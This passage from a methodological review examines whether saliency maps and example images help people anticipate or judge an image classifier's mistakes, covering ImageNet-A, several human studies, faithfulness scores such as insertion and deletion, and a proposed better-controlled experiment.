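The classifier got every ImageNet-A photograph in the experiment wrong, so all the correct images came from ordinary ImageNet. Participants would have scored well without understanding the classifier's decisions if they noticed that photographs with small or off-centre animals looked different and distrusted the classifier on those. Maps could have encouraged this by drawing attention to the background. The gap of 2.83 for ImageNet-A errors therefore mixes the ability to spot an error with the ability to spot an unusual photograph.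 The comparison with standard errors avoids this problem, because those errors come from the same source as the correct images, and in that comparison the gap barely changed.

The photographs that ImageNet-A's filter discarded could serve as the missing control. Adding some of those that ResNet-50 classified correctly would show whether the maps also cause false alarms on unusual photographs.

### How the share of errors changes the result

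Two thirds of the trials were errors, whereas ResNet-50 misclassifies about 23% of ordinary validation images. This matters because maps and examples trade better predictions on errors for worse ones on correct images. The table below combines the probabilities for a typical participant in the proportions of the experiment, and then in ordinary proportions with only standard errors:

| | Fidelity, experiment's mix | Fidelity, ordinary mix |
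|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 81% |
| Maps | 63% | 83% |
| Examples | 52% | 75% |
| Both | 58% | 77% |
| Always predict the true category | 34% | 77% |
| Always predict the other category | 66% | 23% |

In the experiment's mix, someone who predicted an error every time would have been more accurate than all four groups without looking at any explanation. In the ordinary mix, maps raise accuracy by only about 2 points, and examples lower it. People might behave differently if errors were rarer, so the second column is an illustration rather than a forecast. The value of an explanation also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and a small rise in false alarms may be acceptable where a missed error is dangerous.

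The experiment tested one classifier, one way of making saliency maps and one way of choosing examples. The classifier, ResNet-50, was already old in 2021, and the results may not apply to models that make fewer or different errors. The results also do not show whether saliency maps or examples are better in general, since examples chosen with a learner less similar to ResNet-50 might have done better.

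Finally, people overseeing a classifier would usually see its answer, whereas participants in this experiment had to predict it. Folke and colleagues present the prediction task as a prerequisite for human oversight, in which people catch and veto a classifier's mistakes. But someone looking at a clear photograph of an accordion labelled "breastplate" needs no explanation to reject the label. Predicting errors matters more when people must decide in advance whether to rely on a classifier, or when it handles too many images for anyone to check each one, though in the second case nobody would be looking at the saliency maps either.

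## Other tests of explanation methods on images a model gets wrong

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, ran a larger experiment than the Bayesian Teaching study. They showed people a classifier's answer and asked whether it was right. Of the explanations tested, including saliency maps, similar training images helped people most on ImageNet photographs, but on dog breeds they made people accept more of the classifier's mistakes.

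### Judging a classifier's answers

The researchers recruited 320 people online. About half judged ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. In each trial, participants saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's answer and confidence, and said whether the answer was correct. They had five practice trials with feedback, then 30 scored trials without it.

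One group saw only the classifier's answer and confidence. Three groups also saw a map. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation highlight regions that support the classifier's answer, while salient object detection highlights the most prominent object and ignores the classifier. The last group saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, the training images from the predicted class whose ResNet-34 representations are most similar to the photograph's.

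For each dataset, the researchers used 150 unmodified images that the classifier got right, 150 unmodified images that it got wrong, and 150 images with computed perturbations. The table shows how often people judged the classifier's answer correctly. The "all" columns include the perturbed images.

| Shown besides the answer | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, classifier right | ImageNet, standard errors | Dogs, all | Dogs, classifier right | Dogs, standard errors |
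|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 85.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 89.1% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Salient object detection | 72.1% | 83.8% | 60.4% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 89.3% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, neighbours helped people both accept the classifier's right answers and reject its wrong ones. The log-odds gap used for the Bayesian Teaching results was 2.22 with confidence only, 2.48 with Grad-CAM and 2.67 with neighbours. The three maps did not differ significantly from each other, even though one of them contains no information about the classifier.

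A follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers gave the same ranking. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%.

### Why neighbours helped on ImageNet but not on dogs

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that neighbours show people what the predicted category looks like. For example, ResNet-34 labelled a bee eater "lorikeet", and the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked. Neighbours also helped people accept correct answers about unusual objects, such as an oddly shaped ladle. Maps often highlighted the main object whether the answer was right or wrong, so they gave people little reason to accept or reject it. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, similarly found that maps helped real users find biases in simple cases but not in complex ones. Fel suggests this is because maps show which parts of an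 image influence a model's output but not what features the model detects there.

The dog breeds were too similar for this to work. When the classifier mistook an Eskimo dog for a malamute, the neighbours were malamutes that looked almost the same, and the maps highlighted the dog's face, which seemed a sensible place to look. People who saw neighbours accepted 73% of answers about unperturbed dog photographs, while people who saw only the classifier's confidence accepted 67%.

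The choice of photographs also affects these rankings. The researchers picked equal numbers of images with high, medium and low confidence among both right and wrong answers, so confidence in their sample did not indicate whether an answer was right. In ordinary data it is a good indicator, and a simple rule that accepts every ImageNet answer with at least 55% confidence is right 80.8% of the time.

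When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unperturbed images to their ordinary frequencies, the ImageNet group that saw only the classifier's confidence scored 84.8%. The best map raised this to 88.8%, and neighbours also added about 4 points, so their advantage over the best map nearly disappeared.

On dogs, reweighting reversed the result. People who saw neighbours reached 82.9%, slightly above the 81.1% of a confidence rule, while every other group fell below the rule. Their tendency to accept the classifier's answers helped because most answers on ordinary dog images are right. The classifier gets about 71% of these images right with high confidence, and people who saw neighbours accepted 97% of those answers, compared with 87% for people who saw only confidence.

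Some of the apparent mistakes may come from debatable labels, which affected about 63% of the medium-confidence ImageNet images that people shown neighbours misjudged. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) had already found that this problem is common. They showed each of a ResNet-101's errors to five workers and asked whether the predicted class was relevant to the image. Counting a prediction as correct when at least four workers said it was relevant cut the network's error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%. "Relevant" is a lenient standard, but a person who accepts such a prediction has not necessarily misunderstood the classifier.

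### Why perturbed images cannot replace natural ones

Neighbours also scored highest on the perturbed ImageNet images, at 75.1%, about 4 points above confidence alone. This doesn't show that they would help as much on natural adversarial images.

The perturbed images started as ordinary validation photographs, with objects of ordinary size in ordinary places. The classifier failed on them because of added noise, but some errors on ImageNet-A are caused by misleading backgrounds and small objects. A map can expose reliance on the background only if the classifier relied on it. Perturbations also tended to produce closely related wrong classes, such as "Shetland sheepdog" for a collie, whereas ImageNet-A leaves out many classes that are hard to tell apart.

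The noise may also be visible. The researchers allowed changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps because images with weaker perturbations often stopped fooling the classifier when saved as JPEGs. They assumed that the remaining artefacts would not influence people. Folke and colleagues chose natural images partly because people can often detect such distortions. The classifier was wrong on every perturbed image, so someone who rejected any photograph that looked grainy would have done well without understanding the classifier.

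An explanation can make a wrong answer on a perturbed image more convincing. Stock and Cisse showed workers whole perturbed images and, in a second study three days apart, only the regions that most supported the network's answer. Agreement with the answer was 22.0% for the whole images and 30.8% for the regions. Some regions made people notice a real object they had overlooked, such as a tripod, while others left out the context that contradicted the label. They present the increase as a benefit, but agreement alone is not enough to tell whether an explanation is useful or misleading.

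### Why the two experiments rank maps and examples differently

Maps helped participants more than examples did in the Bayesian Teaching study. The most likely reason for this reversal is that its participants did not see the classifier's answer. When people see the answer "lorikeet", they have to decide whether the bird is a lorikeet, and pictures of lorikeets help with that. But someone guessing whether a classifier will call an accordion "accordion" or "breastplate" already knows what the object is. They need to know how the classifier will go wrong, and a map that highlights an odd region can at least suggest that it will.

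Several other differences could contribute:

- **Categories.** The Bayesian Teaching study used 30 ImageNet-A classes, most of them easy to tell apart. The 2021 experiment drew on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including many that people don't know well.
- **Examples.** Bayesian Teaching picked two images from each of two categories for their effect on a simulated learner. The nearest neighbours all came from the predicted class and resembled the photograph.
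- **Baseline.** In the 2021 experiment, every participant read a definition of the predicted class and saw three random training images of it before each question. Even the groups with maps had therefore seen examples.
- **Maps.** The two experiments used different saliency methods and different classifiers.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the importance of the visible answer is still a conjecture, though it is consistent with the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that examples helped people confirm right answers when the categories were unfamiliar.

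### Classifiers that match image patches

An explanation produced after a classifier has made its decision may show images that had no part in that decision. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) avoids this with classifiers that decide by comparing images. The simplest, kNN, finds the 20 training images closest to the photograph in ResNet-50's feature space and predicts their most common class.

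The two new classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, start with the 50 training images closest to the photograph. They divide each image into 49 patches, match the photograph's patches to those of each training image, and rank the 50 images by their five best matches. They predict the most common label among the 20 highest-ranked images. Users see five of the images with that label, with the matched patches marked.

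These classifiers did slightly worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images but better on several shifted test sets. EMD-Corr scored 74.9% to ResNet-50's 76.1% on ordinary images, but 37.8% to 36.2% on artistic renditions and 59.4% to 55.0% on images containing a printed pattern designed to fool ResNet-50.

On 5,000 ImageNet-A photographs, accuracy was 0.00% for ResNet-50, 0.32% for kNN, 0.50% for EMD-Corr and 0.46% for CHM-Corr. EMD-Corr classified 25 photographs correctly, about as many as random guessing among 200 classes would. Because the photographs were selected for ResNet-50's errors, small gains over ResNet-50 are weak evidence that a method is better. On 5,000 ObjectNet images, which were not selected for a classifier's errors, ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr had nearly the same accuracy, 36.54% and 36.56%.

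The human study used ordinary ImageNet images with corrected labels and photographs of 200 bird species, half of them misclassified, rather than these shifted test sets. About 60 people judged each classifier's answers. On ImageNet, people judging ResNet-50 with no explanation did best, at 81.6%, compared with 78.9% for EMD-Corr and 75.8% for kNN. Each group judged a different classifier's answers on different images, so this doesn't prove that the explanations were harmful. It is fairer to compare the same classifier with and without the marked patches, which made no significant difference on ImageNet.

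On birds, the marked patches did help. CHM-Corr's users scored 69.7% with them and 65.7% without. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that kNN's explanations fool people into accepting errors, but separating discrimination from willingness to accept gives a different picture. The accuracies below are from the study or follow from its acceptance rates, and the gaps are a recalculation without confidence intervals:

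| Birds | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Average | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 1.83 |
| kNN | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 2.56 |
| EMD-Corr | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 1.74 |
| CHM-Corr | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 1.95 |

People judging kNN had the lowest average but the largest gap. They accepted answers too readily for a test in which half were wrong. If they behaved the same way at each classifier's ordinary error rate on these birds, kNN's users would average about 87% and CHM-Corr's about 81%. The larger gap does not establish that kNN's explanations were better, because its images may have been easier to judge, but these results are also a poor basis for saying that the explanations were worse.

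### Spatial Attention Noise Masking

A different approach hides part of the image before the classifier sees it. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained a network to produce a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The classifier, a ResNet-18, receives

$$x_{\text{masked}} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot N,$$

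where $x$ is the image and $N$ is random noise with the same mean and spread of brightness. Pixels with a mask value near 1 survive, and noise replaces those with a value near 0. The two networks train together, with penalties that push the mask to hide much of the picture and to have smooth edges. The classifier also trains on whole images, so users can compare its answers with and without the mask.

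| Top-1 accuracy | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 70.22% | 1.98% | 57.23% |
| New classifier, whole image | 69.76% | 1.87% | 57.31% |
| New classifier, masked image | 68.02% | 2.09% | 59.97% |

These results do not support Formby and colleagues' claim that the method is robust to natural adversarial examples. The masked classifier beat the ordinary one by 0.11 percentage points on ImageNet-A, or about eight photographs out of 7,500, which is less than the sampling margin of about 0.3 points on each score. The gain of 2.7 points on objects pasted onto new backgrounds is more convincing.

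Even a large gain in accuracy would not show that the masks are faithful explanations, meaning that they reflect how the classifier reached its answer. Accuracy only measures whether the answer matches the true label. If a classifier calls a dragonfly a banana because of a yellow chair, a faithful map highlights the chair and the answer stays wrong. A mask that hides the chair might correct the answer, but it would then describe the new decision rather than the original error.

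The mask guarantees that the masked classifier had no direct access to the pixels that the noise replaced completely. Formby and colleagues therefore call the visible regions sufficient for the answer, but warn against reading the mask as a complete account of the decision. The mask's shape may also carry information, because the mask network receives the whole image. It could learn to draw one outline for birds and another for bottles, and the classifier could use the outline as a clue. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, call this general problem information leakage.

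### Insertion and deletion scores

Researchers usually test faithfulness without human participants, by changing the image and watching the classifier's output. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the two most common scores, which come from the paper on the saliency method RISE. For deletion, a program removes pixels in order of importance according to the map, and records the probability of the class being explained. If $x_k$ is the image after $k$ of $K$ equal steps, the score is the area under the curve:

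$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_c(x_{k-1}) + p_c(x_k)}{2}.$$

Suppose the probability of class $c$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the program removes the image one quarter at a time. The score is 0.21. A worse map might give 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, for a score of 0.70. A lower score is better, because removing important pixels should make the probability drop quickly. Insertion instead adds pixels to an empty image, and a higher score is better.

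Formby and colleagues used these scores on 500 random ImageNet images. Their masks scored 57.5% on insertion and 16.0% on deletion, compared with 57.2% and 18.7% for a simple method that covers one region at a time. They also noticed that some insertion curves rose again near the end, mostly when the classifier was wrong, a difference that an average over all images does not show.

The scores have other weaknesses:

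- Images with missing pixels look unlike the training images, so the output may change because the picture is strange and not because the pixels mattered, as Hesse and colleagues explain.
- Deletion favours sharply focused maps and insertion favours spread-out ones, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022).
- The scores depend on the classifier as well as the map. In an example from *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), two networks produced poor maps of the same drumstick, and deletion preferred one map while insertion preferred the other.
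- A good score does not mean that the altered image produced the answer through the same internal computation as the original, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out.

Other automatic measures have similar problems. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) constructs naive maps that do well on two common measures at once.

Hesse and colleagues propose a score that addresses the problem of strange-looking images. They first retrain the classifier on pictures with one random patch missing, so that the test images resemble its training data. They then delete each of 16 patches in turn and check whether the patches the map ranks highest cause the largest drops in the classifier's output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the best general-purpose method reached only 0.25 on a ResNet-50.

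### Scoring only confident, correct answers

Some tests of saliency methods select images in the opposite way to ImageNet-A. Hesse and colleagues criticise an earlier evaluation that used only the 250 images a model classified correctly with the most confidence. It did so because insertion and deletion scores depend on a model's confidence, and using only confident answers makes different models easier to compare. But 250 images are 0.5% of the ImageNet validation set and are unlikely to represent the rest.

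The bias probably favours maps that simply highlight the object. When a classifier is confident and right, it has often relied on the object, so a method that finds objects can produce the same map as one that identifies what the classifier used. The maps differ when the classifier relies on the background, and the test leaves out most of those cases.

Tests that compare maps with hand-drawn boxes have the same limitation, because the boxes mark the object of the true class. Nguyen and colleagues therefore calculated three such scores only for images that ResNet-34 classified correctly. The scores hardly predicted how well people judged the model's answers. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The correlations for extremal perturbation and for dog images were close to zero.

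### Separate scores for right and wrong answers

Some recent work also scores saliency methods on images the model gets wrong. *Less is More* (2025) adds a measure of whether a method can find what led a model to a wrong prediction. *PhaseWin* (2026) tests each of three classifiers on 5,000 correctly classified and 2,000 misclassified images, drawn in random order from the ImageNet validation set. For each error, it explains both the class the model chose and the true class, because the evidence for "breastplate" may be in a different part of the image from the evidence for "accordion".

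*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight methods on models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, its own method, VTRACE, had the best insertion score both when the model was right (0.603) and when it was wrong (0.591). The paper concludes that the improvement does not depend on whether the answer is correct. VTRACE's first place in both cases supports this, but its lead over the next best method was much smaller on wrong answers (0.019) than on right ones (0.043).

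Random errors from a standard test set are a better sample than confident successes, but they are still errors on standard images. No published comparison seems to add natural adversarial images as a separate group.

### The comparison that is still missing

A sound test would use the same true classes in four groups of photographs, with similar pairs of true and wrong answers:

| Source of the photographs | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
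|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary correct images | Standard errors |
| The websites used for ImageNet-A | Photographs that the filter discarded | Natural adversarial images |

The test needs the discarded photographs because otherwise someone who simply distrusts unusual pictures could seem able to tell the classifier's errors from its correct answers. Suppose someone predicts an error on 60% of pictures from the new websites and 20% of ImageNet pictures, whether or not the classifier is right. If all the errors come from the new websites and all the correct answers come from ImageNet, this person appears to have a log-odds gap of 1.79. If both sources include right and wrong answers, the gap can be measured within each source, where it is zero.

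A simpler test could use a newer classifier such as CLIP, which gets about 77% of ImageNet-A right, so the set includes both images it classifies correctly and images it gets wrong. The labels would need careful checking, though. If 10% of them are wrong, as Guo's volunteer found, those errors could account for up to four in ten of CLIP's apparent mistakes.

The test would also need more photographs than the 30 or so of each kind in the Bayesian Teaching study. If the effect of a map varies between images with a standard deviation of 17 points, as Yang, Folke and Shafto found, then an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference between two kinds of error requires about

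$$2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 17}{7}\right)^2 \approx 92$$

photographs of each kind. Showing some participants the classifier's answer and asking others to predict it, with the same photographs and explanations, would also test whether the task is what reversed the ranking of maps and examples.
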